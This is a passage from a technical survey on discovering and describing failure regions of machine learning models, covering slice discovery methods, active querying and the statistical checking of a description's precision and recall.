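The available data is often too thin to show which edit is best, so the method gives each edit's Q a margin of uncertainty:

β√(ρ₀/ρ)

Here ρ is the density of labelled records inside the rule that the edit changes, ρ₀ is the density of the original data over the whole space, and β sets how cautious the search is. Quadrupling the number of records in the rule halves the margin. The method compares two edits, the one with the best current estimate and the one with the highest upper limit among the rest, and queries the network inside the rules they change. This limits queries to edits that could still turn out to be the best. The search stops when the lower limit of the leading edit exceeds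 the upper limit of every other edit.

To create a record that satisfies a rule, the method takes a real record that doesn't and changes only the fields the rule mentions. For "fog at least 60", it would take a logged scene with fog at 35 and give it a random fog value between 60 and 100. It creates several such records and queries the one furthest from those already labelled. Lu and Ester first tried entirely random records, which worked badly, probably because they looked nothing like the data.

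As reported earlier, most of the benefit came from having more answers, not from choosing them cleverly. Lu and Ester's method reached a precision of 80% and a recall of 69%. Two other rule methods, with 24 rules each, had higher precision but, like the traffic-island rule, very low recall. One that combines anchors had a precision of 88% and a recall of 12%, and one that extracts a decision tree had 92% and 22%.

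The method described what the network predicts, but a tester with a simulator could apply it to the failure test instead. Q could then favor leaving out a correct rule if failures were rare. For the braking model, the correct rule raises accuracy from 92% to 100%, which more than offsets the rule's penalty. If only one scene in 1,000 failed, a perfect rule would add 0.001 to accuracy but incur a penalty of 0.01, so having no rules would give the highest Q. Using balanced accuracy would avoid this. Lu and Ester also warn that the search can miss better rule sets because it considers only one edit at a time, and that the created records bias its accuracy estimates.

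### When people supply the answers

Without a simulator, the main limit on queries may be a person's time. In *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2023) start with a trained image classifier and a pool of unlabelled images, and try to find groups of similar mistakes with as few labels as possible. Running the classifier takes almost no compute, but only a person can tell whether its prediction is wrong.

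The method links two images if each is among the other's nearest neighbours in the classifier's internal representation. A failure pattern is a connected group of at least ten misclassified images. A Gaussian process estimates how likely each unlabelled image is to belong to an undiscovered pattern, based on the results for nearby labelled images and the class the classifier predicted. In each round, the method picks 25 images, balancing high estimates against variety. Once a pattern is confirmed, the method treats its images as correctly classified so that the search moves elsewhere.

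Nguyen and Nguyen tested this on 15 sets of about 6,000 images:

| How the method picks images | Share labelled before the first pattern | Patterns found with 20% labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, likely mistakes only | 11% | 33% |
| Gaussian process, equal weight on variety | 16% | 31% |
| Variety only | 36% | 7% |
| Random | 33% | 6% |
| BADGE | 40% | 2% |
| Coreset | 44% | 2% |

BADGE and Coreset, two established active learning methods, did worse than random selection. Nguyen and Nguyen suspect that this is because active learning is designed to refine the boundary between classes, whereas a tester wants to find clusters of mistakes. A simpler possible reason is that active learning normally retrains the classifier after each batch, but here the classifier had to stay fixed. Without retraining, neither method's later choices depend on which images turned out to be misclassified.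 The variety-only version ignores the same information and did about as badly. The result is good evidence that a tester should use the outcomes of earlier queries to choose later ones, but weaker evidence against active learning in general.

Even the best version needed about 660 labels to find its first pattern, and after 1,200 it had found only a third of the patterns. It also outputs image clusters rather than rules. In one dataset, a person could see that one cluster had dark backgrounds and another had tilted photographs. But darkness and tilt weren't fields in the data, so no rule learner could have named them.

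## Describing failures on images and text, where fields must first be made

A tester can describe a driving simulator's failures using its named settings, but photographs and sentences come only with pixels and tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model reads). Somebody has to make named fields for them before a tester can describe the failures. Nguyen and Nguyen's clusters of dark and tilted photographs had no readable rule because they lacked such fields.

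### Why pixels and tokens are poor fields

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. The halving search could handle that many fields, since it would need at most 19 queries for each blocking field, but the hybrids it tests would be hard to interpret. If the tester copies half of the pixels from a photograph that a classifier gets right into one that it gets wrong, the result is a collage of two pictures. The classifier may fail on it just because its training data contained nothing similar, and the collage may have no correct label at all.

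The search result would also be useless. Even if one pixel does switch the classifier from right to wrong, a different part of the scene would fall on that pixel in a photograph taken one step to the left. The properties an engineer wants to name, such as darkness or a sitting animal, depend on thousands of pixels together, so limits on single pixels can't express them.

Tokens have the same faults. Adding a word at the start of a sentence moves every later token to a new position, and swapping the fourth words of two sentences usually leaves both ungrammatical. A tester can instead check whether a word occurs anywhere in the text, but this misses related texts that use different words. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that seems to label harmless comments about Muslims as toxic. A search for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments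 that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey.

### What testers use instead

One substitute is to have another model label every photograph for the same set of attributes, such as the animal's colour, its pose and the lighting.

A field can also be a direction in an embedding, the list of numbers that a neural network computes for an input. Inputs with similar content get similar lists. Failures may lie mostly in one direction, but that direction has no name.

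The third is a condition in plain language, such as "the comment is about Muslims". A language model labels each text by whether it meets the condition, which makes the condition a true-or-false field. Yang, Hong and colleagues use such conditions to find comments that a word search misses.

| Field | Can a person read it? | Can a tester change it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator setting | Yes | Yes |
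| Pixel or token | Not usefully | Yes, but the result is often unnatural |
| Attribute | Yes | Not in an existing photograph |
| Direction in an embedding | Only once somebody names it | Not directly |
| Plain-language condition | Yes | Roughly, by having a model rewrite the text |

The last column is the main difficulty. Product set learning changes one field and holds the others constant, but we can't directly change only the posture of a bear in a photograph. An image generator can draw a standing bear, but it may also change the background. Most methods for images therefore use passive learning, as defined earlier. They run the model once on a fixed collection of labelled examples and search the results for slices, which are subsets of the data that share a describable property and have a high error rate.

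### Slices as clusters in an embedding

Early slice discovery methods clustered the failures in an embedding and then had a person or a captioning model describe each cluster. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2024), in *PRIME*, object that inputs can be close in an embedding without sharing a meaning, so the descriptions are poor. One such method produced the description "a photo of skiing at sandal".

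In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues try to measure whether a slice is coherent. Straight-line distance in an embedding is a poor guide to this, so they link every example to its k nearest neighbours and count only these links. The manifold compactness of a slice is the number of links between its members divided by the number of members. If k is 10 and the average member has seven of its neighbours inside the slice, the compactness is 7. The full dataset always scores k, the highest possible value, so the measure is useful only for comparing slices of the same size.

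Their algorithm gives each example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximizes

Σ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

where lᵢ is the model's loss on example i (larger for worse mistakes) and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the nearest neighbours of i. The weights may add up to at most a set share of the dataset. A larger λ favours tightly linked examples over the worst mistakes.

Yu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a benchmark of 886 trained image classifiers with known slices. Of the ten images it ranked highest, 47% to 61% belonged to the known slice, depending on the slice's type, compared with 36% to 53% for the best older method. Somebody still has to describe the set of images that the algorithm outputs.

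### HiBug2: attributes first, slices second

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) makes the readable fields first, then looks for slices. A GPT model that accepts images proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole. To find attributes that vary in the data, the method shows GPT pairs of images and asks how they differ. It also asks what would make the task hard, such as what could make two kinds of bear look alike. It then lists possible tags for each attribute, and GPT gives every image one tag per attribute. The whole process takes about half an hour for 10,000 images, with 50 queries running in parallel.

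A candidate slice is a combination of tags, such as "colour white, pose sitting". With 72 attributes, the most that Chen and colleagues tried, and four tags for each, there would be about 3.8 million combinations of three tags. The method saves most of the computation by ignoring any combination with fewer than ten images. Adding a tag can never increase the number of images, so if only eight show a white, sitting bear, the search can skip every longer combination that includes those two tags. It starts with single tags, keeps those with at least ten images, combines them into pairs, and continues in the same way. This was 115 times as fast as checking every combination of three attributes, and 510 times as fast for four.

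The method can't use error rates to prune the search in this way, because part of a slice may have a higher or lower error rate than the whole. Instead, it applies them at the end, when it reports slices whose accuracy is more than 20 percentage points below the model's overall accuracy and drops any slice that is more accurate than a shorter combination containing it.

Each reported slice is a product set. For "white and sitting", the colour and pose lists contain one tag each, and every other attribute's list contains all of its tags. HiBug2 reports a product set with longer lists as many slices. If a classifier fails on teddy bears in any of three pale colours and any of four poses, a person would call that one failure region. HiBug2 could report it as 12 combinations of colour and pose, each repeated with different third tags.

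This helps to explain the very large counts. On photographs of five kinds of bear, Chen and colleagues found 1,086 error slices for the classifier ResNet18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP. They found 11,357 for a model that estimates people's poses. They say that different slices need not be different bugs. When they retrained ResNet18 on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears, its accuracy on that slice rose from 50% to 87.5%. Accuracy also rose from 84.0% to 86.2% on error slices that shared one of the two tags, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on those that shared neither.

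Some slices will also qualify by luck. If a model is right on 78% of all images, a ten-image slice that is no harder than the rest has about a 5% chance of containing the five mistakes required to qualify.

HiBug2 also predicts failing slices that the data doesn't contain. One way is to take a known error slice and replace one tag with the most similar tag of the same attribute, much as Shi and colleagues moved one field by one grid step from a failure. The other is to ask GPT which combinations ought to be hard, without telling it anything about the model. Performance on the predicted slices changed as follows, relative to overall performance:

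| How HiBug2 predicted the slices | Classification | Pose estimation | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing one tag | −7.6% | −34.5% | −64.6% |
| Asking GPT | −18.4% | −27.2% | −18.0% |

In classification, GPT's general knowledge was a better guide than the model's known failures. The figures are averages over only 100, 20 and 40 slices for the three tasks, so their exact values matter less than the fact that all six are negative.

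### Relations between objects

In *SliceLens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a conjunction of tags can't capture how objects relate. Suppose a detector misses bicycles when a person partly hides them. The tags "bicycle", "partly hidden" and "person present" also fit a street where a car partly hides the bicycle and a person stands ten metres away. SliceLens instead writes each hypothesis as a phrase, such as "bicycle obscured by a person", and uses a vision-language model (one that answers questions about pictures) to check whether a marked region of the image fits the phrase.

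The team built a benchmark from about 12,000 images, with expert-defined slices. Of the ten regions that SliceLens ranked highest for each slice, 73% belonged to that slice, compared with 31% for an adapted version of HiBug, the predecessor of HiBug2. In a revised version of the paper, *GH-ESD* (2025), the team ran HiBug2 itself with newer language models, and HiBug2 reached 63%. Among the five highest-ranked regions, the two methods were almost equal, at 78% and 77%. Most of the original gap therefore came from comparing SliceLens with a weak competitor.

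The phrases did give a much shorter list to read, with 102 entries compared with 3,666 tag combinations from HiBug2. About 74% of the phrases and 36% of the combinations were relevant to a known slice. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the relevance and had also helped to write the phrases, so its ratings may be biased towards them.

The objection is good, but it concerns the choice of fields more than the word "and". *GH-ESD* has an occlusion attribute, with values such as "by person" and "by car". Once that attribute exists, "bicycle, hidden by a person" is an ordinary conjunction and so a product set. A computed field removed the interaction between speed and fog in the same way. But any pair of objects can be related in many ways, and somebody has to think of the right one. A language model was surprisingly good at this. Phrases based only on its general knowledge of the task scored 62%, phrases derived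 from the images scored 21%, and the two sets together scored 73%.

### Active slice discovery

Sometimes only a person can tell whether two mistakes are of the same kind. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, ask how few such judgements are enough. In their example, GPT-5 wrongly answers that Montreal is further north than London and that somebody moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. The method shows the second mistake to an annotator, who confirms that it belongs with the first. As the annotator's judgements accumulate, the method uses them to train a slice classifier, which predicts whether other examples belong to the slice.

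The paper uses "oracle" for the human annotator, who answers queries about whether an input belongs to a slice, whereas a software tester's oracle decides whether a run failed. The method saves human labour. The model under test has already produced its outputs and isn't run on new inputs, so the method can't discover how the model behaves on inputs outside the collection.

Zhang, Wald and colleagues experimented on online comments from a toxicity dataset. Some slices grouped comments by the people they were about, such as women or Christians, and others by readers' reactions, such as "disagree". They compared two kinds of features. One was the raw numbers in the second-to-last layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The other came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text.

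On the "disagree" slice, the best results were:

| Features | Slice classifier | Accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw layer | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 of 12,504 |
| Raw layer | Linear | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 of 12,416 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Linear | 83.0% | 1,000 |

Zhang, Wald and colleagues report that, across several slices, 2% to 10% of the labels gave accuracy close to that of full labelling. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because each is the highest test accuracy that the set-up reached at any point, and the neural network needed careful tuning. Accuracy can also be high on a rare slice even when the classifier misses most of its members. With a linear classifier, a few hundred labels were enough for the slices about women and Christians, but those for "disagree" and "sad" barely improved before 1,000 labels.

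Asking the annotator about the examples the slice classifier was least certain of worked best. The annotator already knows the slice, unlike in Nguyen and Nguyen's search for unknown patterns, so the method only has to find the slice's boundary.

### Testing a description on new inputs

A language model can write a plausible description of almost any failure. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined published cases in which researchers had used an interpretability tool to suggest the cause of a language model's odd behaviour. Given only a description of the behaviour, language models named the same cause within their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Finding out which description is right is harder, because the tester needs new inputs that match each description.

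*DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) partly solves this problem for text classifiers. The method clusters texts by embedding and picks the clusters with high error rates. One language model describes a cluster, and another checks which texts fit the description. These two steps repeat up to five times, stopping early if the description fits more than 80% of the texts inside the cluster and less than 20% of those outside.

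That standard is looser than it sounds. If the cluster makes up 5% of the data and a description only just passes, the matching texts inside the cluster make up 4% of the data and those outside it make up 19%. Only about one matching text in six would then come from the cluster.

A language model then writes new texts that fit the description, or the method retrieves them from an unlabelled pool. Menon and Srivastava retrained the classifier on these texts. On news articles, 1,000 generated texts raised accuracy to 83.4%, compared with 80.7% for texts generated from examples without a description. Menon and Srivastava didn't test whether the old classifier failed on the new texts, which would have checked the description directly.

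Newer methods query the model more. *ProbeLLM* (2026) collects a language model's failures and groups them by topic and by how the answer was wrong. To describe a group, it gives a second language model the group's typical failures, along with pairs that each contain a borderline failure and a similar question the first model answered correctly. Like the last two hybrids in a halving search, these pairs show what changes when the answer changes. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, use reinforcement learning to train a question writer, whose questions get more detailed as training continues.

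The most thorough test of a description comes from materials science. In *MLIP Detective*, Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2026) examined MACE-MPA-0, a learned model that predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms. On an existing benchmark, the model made large errors in 5 of 36 cases, and all five involved nickel or cobalt and a substance containing oxygen. A system built on the language model Claude Opus 5 wrote three hypotheses, chose one and recorded its predictions before testing further. It predicted that the same fault would appear with six more metals, and with fluorine but not sulphur.

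Three agents then tested the hypothesis in parallel. The first tested where the fault occurs, the second what causes it, and the third whether it matters in practice. The first ran the model on all 112 combinations of 14 metals and 8 substances on their surfaces. It counted a failure when the model predicted a higher energy for the metal and substance together than for the two apart. Of the 40 combinations in the predicted block, 27 failed, and none of the 72 outside it did, so on this grid the description has a precision of 68% and a recall of 100%.

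The block contains every pairing of eight metals with five substances, probably because of how the training data was prepared. The data came from physics calculations that applied a correction only when certain metals occurred with oxygen or fluorine. Okuno and colleagues think that mixing corrected and uncorrected energies caused the fault. If so, the model's failures form a product set because people wrote a condition into the rules for preparing the data.

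Because other researchers had already reported the problem, Okuno and colleagues can't rule out that Claude's training data included it, and they didn't confirm these 27 failures with reference calculations. They did confirm a different fault that an earlier version of the system had found. MACE-MPA-0 predicts an energy barrier of 0.208 electronvolts when carbon monoxide leaves a copper surface, while the reference calculation gives 0.022.

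### When the labels are wrong

A labelling model can be wrong about whether a photograph shows fog. Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags rarely change a slice's average performance, which is true of common tags but not of rare ones.

Suppose 5% of photographs show fog, and a detector fails on 60% of those and on 5% of the rest. The labelling model recognises 80% of the foggy photographs and wrongly tags 5% of the clear ones. Because there are so many clear photographs, more than half of the "foggy" slice is clear, and its failure rate is 30% instead of 60%. The detector's overall failure rate is about 8%, so the slice exceeds it by more than HiBug2's threshold of 20 points. If the labelling model wrongly tags 10% of the clear photographs, the slice's failure rate drops to 21%, and HiBug2 would miss the slice.

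When tagging errors are unrelated to the detector's failures, a tester can correct for them. If the detector fails on 30% of the photographs tagged as foggy and 5% of those without fog, and a person checks a sample of the tagged photographs and finds that 46% really show fog, then the true failure rate in fog, x, satisfies 0.46x + 0.54 × 5% = 30%, so x is about 60%.

The correction doesn't work if both models struggle with the same pictures. Suppose the detector misses the bicycle in 50 of 100 photographs where it is partly hidden. If the labelling model also overlooks the obstruction in 40 of those 50, the "partly hidden" slice contains 60 photographs and only 10 failures. The other 40 failures are tagged "fully visible", so they are wrongly counted as failures on unobstructed bicycles. A labelling model can also make the opposite error. If it writes "blurred" whenever it can't recognise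 an object, the "blurred" slice will be full of failures even if blur has nothing to do with them.

*GH-ESD* tries to filter out bad matches using the vision-language model's confidence. If a description is right, errors should become more common as the match gets stronger, so the method keeps only descriptions that show this trend. It rejected "bicycle at night", for example, because errors became rarer with stronger matches. The filter raised the F1 of description selection by only 3.7% on average. It also can't detect shared blind spots, because the confidence is then wrong in the same places as the tag.

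*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate labelling model. It works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict readable concepts, such as "dark skin" in a photograph of a skin lesion, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. A tester can set one concept at a time to present or absent and see how the class prediction changes, so the concepts serve as readable fields, like simulator settings. In principle, the halving search would work on them, with the mistaken concept predictions as the failing seed and the true values as the passing reference. But this requires a model built with a concept layer, and training one usually requires examples with labelled concepts.

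## Checking a description before relying on it

The search on the braking model produced the description "fog at least 60 and sun at most 20", and a language model can produce a similarly definite description for photographs. Either description is only a hypothesis until the tester runs the model being tested on new inputs and measures the description's precision and recall. These are calculated the same way for hand-coded software and learned models.

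### Tests inside the region

To check precision, the tester draws random scenes that fit the description and runs the model on them. Suppose the tester runs 59 scenes and all of them fail. If only 95% of the described scenes failed, the chance of 59 failures in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%, and at any lower rate it would be smaller still. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the described scenes fail. In general, supporting a failure rate of 1 − ε with confidence 1 − δ takes

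n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

failures without a single pass.

Good descriptions often miss this standard. A description with a true precision of 99% still has a 45% chance of at least one pass in 59 tests. A tester who expects this can support the same claim by planning 93 tests and allowing one pass, or 124 tests and allowing two. The plan has to be chosen before testing starts. A tester who plans 59 tests but extends the run to 93 after seeing one pass would accept a region with a 95% failure rate 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

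The tester also needs more tests after looking at many candidate regions. If 20 candidates each have a true failure rate of 95%, there is a 63% chance that the model fails all 59 tests in at least one of them. Dividing the permitted 5% by 20 leaves 0.25% for each candidate, which requires 117 tests. With 400 candidates, each would need 176 tests. The number of candidates used in this calculation must include those the tester discarded.

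If the simulator is noisy, running each scene only once makes the test too strict. When the model fails in 80% of runs inside its region, the tester would almost never see 59 failures in a row, even with a perfect description. The tester should either repeat each scene and take the majority result, or claim a lower failure rate.

### Tests outside the region

For recall, the tester draws scenes that don't fit the description. No failures in 3,000 such tests means, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate outside is at most about 0.1%. (A quick rule for n tests without a failure is 3/n.)

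The recall this implies depends on the size of the region. The fog-and-sun region fills 8.4% of the space, so an outside failure rate of 0.1% would leave recall at about 99%. If the region filled only 0.1% of the space, there could be as many failures outside as inside, and recall could be as low as 50%. Showing that recall is at least 90% for this smaller region would take about 27,000 tests. Since the precision and recall checks each have a 5% chance of being wrong, both conclusions hold with 90% confidence.

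Any failure outside the region can also be the failing seed for another search.

### Why the search's own queries don't count

Checking a description against the dozens of model runs from the search can overstate its precision. In the speed-times-fog example, the value search from the seed (100, 100) tried only scenes with speed at 100 or fog at 100. The description "both above 50" is right about every one of them, which suggests a precision of 100%, but its precision on new scenes is 61%.

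Recall has the same problem. If the braking model also has the speed-and-wetness failures from the earlier example, a search that starts from a slow car on a dry road finds only failures that fit the fog-and-sun description. The description's recall then appears to be 100%, when it is actually 73%.

The bias can also make a description look worse than it is. If the tester sets the fog limit at 59 instead of 60, only one of the 42 described fog values is wrong. But a search that spends half its queries near the limit will produce a far higher share of passes than one in 42.

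Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Regional Descriptors*, measured a related effect on trained models. They built boxes around single inputs within which a model's prediction stays about the same, and called a box maximal if moving any side outwards would take in a different prediction. Of one method's boxes, 60% were maximal when judged on the data used to build them, but only 6% were when judged on new random inputs.

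Slices of photographs can mislead in the same way. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, suspect that tools designed to find errors select the photographs in a group that the model gets wrong and leave out the ones it gets right. The slice then seems to show that the model fails on the whole group.

Some methods require a description to agree with the model's answer to every past query. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) set this requirement in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* for a rule-based surrogate that they update as new answers arrive. They state that meeting it guarantees nothing about untried inputs.

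### Which inputs to draw

So far, a "random scene" has meant one in which each field is equally likely to take any of its values. In real driving, some values are more common than others, and both estimates can change a great deal depending on how the tester draws scenes.

The description "both above 50" has 61% precision if all speeds are equally common. If drivers slow down in thick fog, so that the scenes inside the square have speeds between 50 and 60, its precision drops to 18%.

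Recall can shift even further. The fog-and-sun region covers 73% of the failures when the tester draws scenes uniformly. Suppose that only 0.02% of real scenes combine thick fog with a low sun, while 2% have a fast car on a very wet road. The same description would then cover about 1% of the failures in real use, although its region is the larger of the two in the simulator.

The right distribution for test inputs depends on what the tester wants to know. Dandl and colleagues drew inputs uniformly for some of their boxes because they wanted to describe the model, not the process that generated its data. A company deciding which fault to fix first should draw from its driving logs. It can also reweight uniform tests by how often each scene occurs in use, but a few heavily weighted tests may then dominate the result. However, 3,000 logged scenes without a failure are no evidence about conditions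 the logs don't contain.

### What balanced accuracy hides

As mentioned earlier, balanced accuracy can be high despite poor precision, and the gap widens as failures get rarer. For a description that covers every failing input and wrongly includes 1% of the passing ones, the scores are:

| Share of inputs that fail | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 50% |
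| 0.1% | 99.5% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 1% |

In the last row, an engineer who investigates 100 inputs that match the description will find about one failure. The choice of test set can also hide this. If a tester ensures that at least 10% of the test inputs fail, the same description will have a measured precision of 92% or more.

### When the description keeps changing

When a description fails its check, the tester usually revises it, and the new version needs its own check. The tester doesn't know beforehand how many revisions there will be, and so can't divide the 5% by a fixed number of candidates.

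Neider and Ghosh (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Explanations of Machine Learning Models via Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, give a rule for this. One program proposes a description as a logical formula, and another tests it on new random inputs. Any input on which the formula and the model disagree goes back to the first program, which writes a new formula that fits all the counterexamples so far. In round i, the number of tests is

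(i · ln 2 − ln δ) / ε, rounded up.

The term i · ln 2 halves the permitted chance of a wrong acceptance each round. With δ at 5%, that chance is 2.5% in the first round, 1.25% in the second and so on. The total over all rounds never exceeds 5%. If ε is also 5%, the first round takes 74 tests, the tenth takes 199, and all ten together take 1,366.

A formula that passes is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with confidence of at least 1 − δ, it is wrong on less than a fraction ε of inputs. This guarantee assumes that the tester draws inputs independently from one fixed distribution, and it applies only to that distribution. The proof also assumes that the model is a fixed function, so it doesn't cover a simulator that can give different outputs for the same input. The loop may never end if the permitted formulas can't express the boundary, but it always ends if the tester permits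 only finitely many formulas, such as ranges from a dictionary joined by "and".

The guarantee can be uninformative when failures are rare. If a model fails on 0.1% of inputs, the description "never fails" is wrong on only 0.1% of inputs and meets a 5% limit. Neider and Ghosh let the user restrict the description to part of the input space, but the test inputs must then come from that part too. If they are drawn from the whole space and only 1% fall in that part, any description of it is wrong on at most 1% of the draws and also meets the limit.

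Neider and Ghosh used the method to describe the predictions of a decision tree and of neural networks. To describe failures instead, a tester would have to replace the predicted class with the result of the failure test.

### A guarantee that allows chosen queries

All these checks need new random runs in addition to the search. In *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026) prove a bound for a description learned from queries chosen during the search. They worked on a simulated race in which a drone with a learned controller has to overtake another and fly through a gate. The reachable set contains every starting state from which the drone succeeds without breaking a constraint, so the states outside it form the failure region.

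The method starts with a pool of several thousand random states that it hasn't simulated. It picks the state where its surrogate is most likely to be wrong, usually near the estimated boundary, runs the simulator and refits the surrogate. It stops when the estimated error is low everywhere else in the pool. If the surrogate needed only a few of the pool's states to reach its final form, it probably works on new states too, and the bound makes this precise. The method checks its error estimates against a separate set of about 100 random runs.

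With about 90% confidence, the final surrogate's error rate is at most ε̄ + α + ε_α. The first term depends on how many states the method picked, and the other two are tolerances that the user sets. This bound was about 0.10 when two fields varied, 0.17 with three and 0.21 with four. Most of it comes from the two tolerances, whose sum Deglurkar and colleagues raised from 0.08 to 0.15 and then 0.20 because learning became harder and they wanted to keep the number of runs low.

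These bounds are loose for a description of rare failures. On the braking model, which fails on about 8% of scenes, a surrogate that never predicted a failure would have an error rate below 0.10. An older method that used only random runs reached bounds as low as 0.003, but it needed more runs, couldn't change the shape of the learned set, and its bounds covered only unsafe states wrongly called safe.

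The proof assumes the pool and the separate runs are independent random samples. In the experiments, the method used the same separate runs in every round, so those runs somewhat influenced which states it picked. Deglurkar and colleagues consider this dependence weak and say their results support the bound.

### Certifying a box

In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) look for the largest cube around an input in which a simple explanation of a model stays accurate enough. They point out that if the explanation is a constant, the task becomes certifying that the model's answer doesn't change. A tester could use "fails" as the constant and grow a cube around a failing input.

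The algorithm runs up to Q queries in a cube. If none breaks the requirement, it tries a larger cube and queries only the newly added shell. If one does, it tries a size between the last success and the failure. The simplest version draws its queries uniformly. The most elaborate version repeatedly drops the better-scoring half of its sampling areas and concentrates on the rest. It needs a numerical score, such as the car's distance from the obstacle, because pass/fail results alone don't show which failing scenes are closest to passing.

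With Q uniform queries, the chance of missing the worst part of the shell is at most exp(−Q·F), where F is the share of the shell whose score is within a chosen margin of the worst. If F is 0.1%, 3,000 queries reduce that chance to at most 5%, as in the recall check. But F is unknown. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the sampled scores, which would not reflect a small pocket of passing scenes that no query has hit.

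They tested the algorithm on an artificial function with up to 10,000 fields, where the correct half-width of the cube was 1 divided by the number of fields. With 1,000 fields and 10,000 queries per cube, all three versions came within about 10% of the correct value. The versions took 0.6 to 14 seconds, while an adapted optimization tool took almost five minutes. But with ten fields, one version certified an average half-width of 0.117 when the limit was 0.1, so at least some of its cubes were too large to meet the requirement. On trained image classifiers and tabular models, the versions mostly gave similar results, but the correct answer there is unknown.

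A cube is a poor shape for a readable description because every field gets the same width. Around the braking model's seed, with fog at 80 and sun at 10, each field can move by only 10 within the largest cube. This restricts the 62 irrelevant fields as tightly as fog and sun, so the cube contains fewer than one in 10⁴³ of all scenes. It is better to find the relevant fields first and let the others vary freely during certification.

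### Stability and length

Repeating the whole search with a new failing seed, new passing references and new simulator seeds shows how much of the description was due to chance. Dandl and colleagues measure agreement by dividing the number of inputs in both boxes by the number in at least one. If a second search on the braking model gives "fog at least 62 and sun at most 19", its overlap with the original is (39 × 20)/(41 × 21) = 91%. In the speed-times-fog example, where the fields interact, the descriptions found from the seeds (100, 55) and (55, 100) overlap by only 10%, although each has 95% precision.

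High overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a search that always uses the same reference can miss the same field every time. Improving a box can also make it less stable. Dandl and colleagues added a step that tests new inputs in strips along the sides of each box, cuts off bad strips and adds good ones. Precision and coverage (the share of inputs inside the box) rose for every method, but repeated runs agreed less. The step took an average of 57,000 extra queries. At half a minute per query, a simulator would need about 20 days to run them.

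A tester can often choose between a short description and a more accurate one. For the braking model with both failure regions, the options include:

| Description | Conditions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog at least 60 | 1 | 23% | 83% |
| Fog at least 60 and sun at most 20 | 2 | 100% | 73% |
| The same, or speed at least 90 and wetness at least 70 | 4 | 100% | 100% |

Dropping a condition joined by "and" can only enlarge the region, so it can't lower recall, and the tester needs to recheck only precision. If 59 new tests all fail without the condition, the shorter description is probably good enough. But each shortened version is another candidate, which adds to the number of tests required.

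### Whether people can use it

Johnson and colleagues studied whether people can turn slices into correct descriptions. Fifteen computer science students looked at sets of 20 photographs and described where they thought a trained image model failed. Of the 60 sets, 40 came from two slice discovery tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, and 20 were random selections of the model's mistakes. The researchers collected up to 40 photographs that matched each description. They called the description correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

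Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching photographs, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random mistakes, and only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant. Some verdicts are probably wrong, since an accuracy near 70% measured on 15 photographs has a standard error of 12 points.

A description that fitted the slice well was no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched the description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all the descriptions based on the two tools. Three participants described each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices.

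*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested giving people finished descriptions instead. Participants looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs with help from a trained detector. One group first practised on examples from ten regions and read guidance on when to trust the detector in each. Each condition had about 50 participants, who each judged 20 photographs. Accuracy was 82.6% with this training and 77.2% without it, a statistically significant difference.

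It is less clear that the descriptions caused the improvement. Another group practised on examples from regions Domino had found, without reading descriptions, and reached 80.4%. The 2.2-point gap between the two trained groups is only slightly larger than its standard error. Also showing the advice beside each photograph didn't help, with accuracy at 79.9%.

In a second experiment, participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, and the training made no difference (74.4% with it and 75.0% without). People alone scored 53% and the model alone 73%, so there may have been few questions where overruling the model would have helped.
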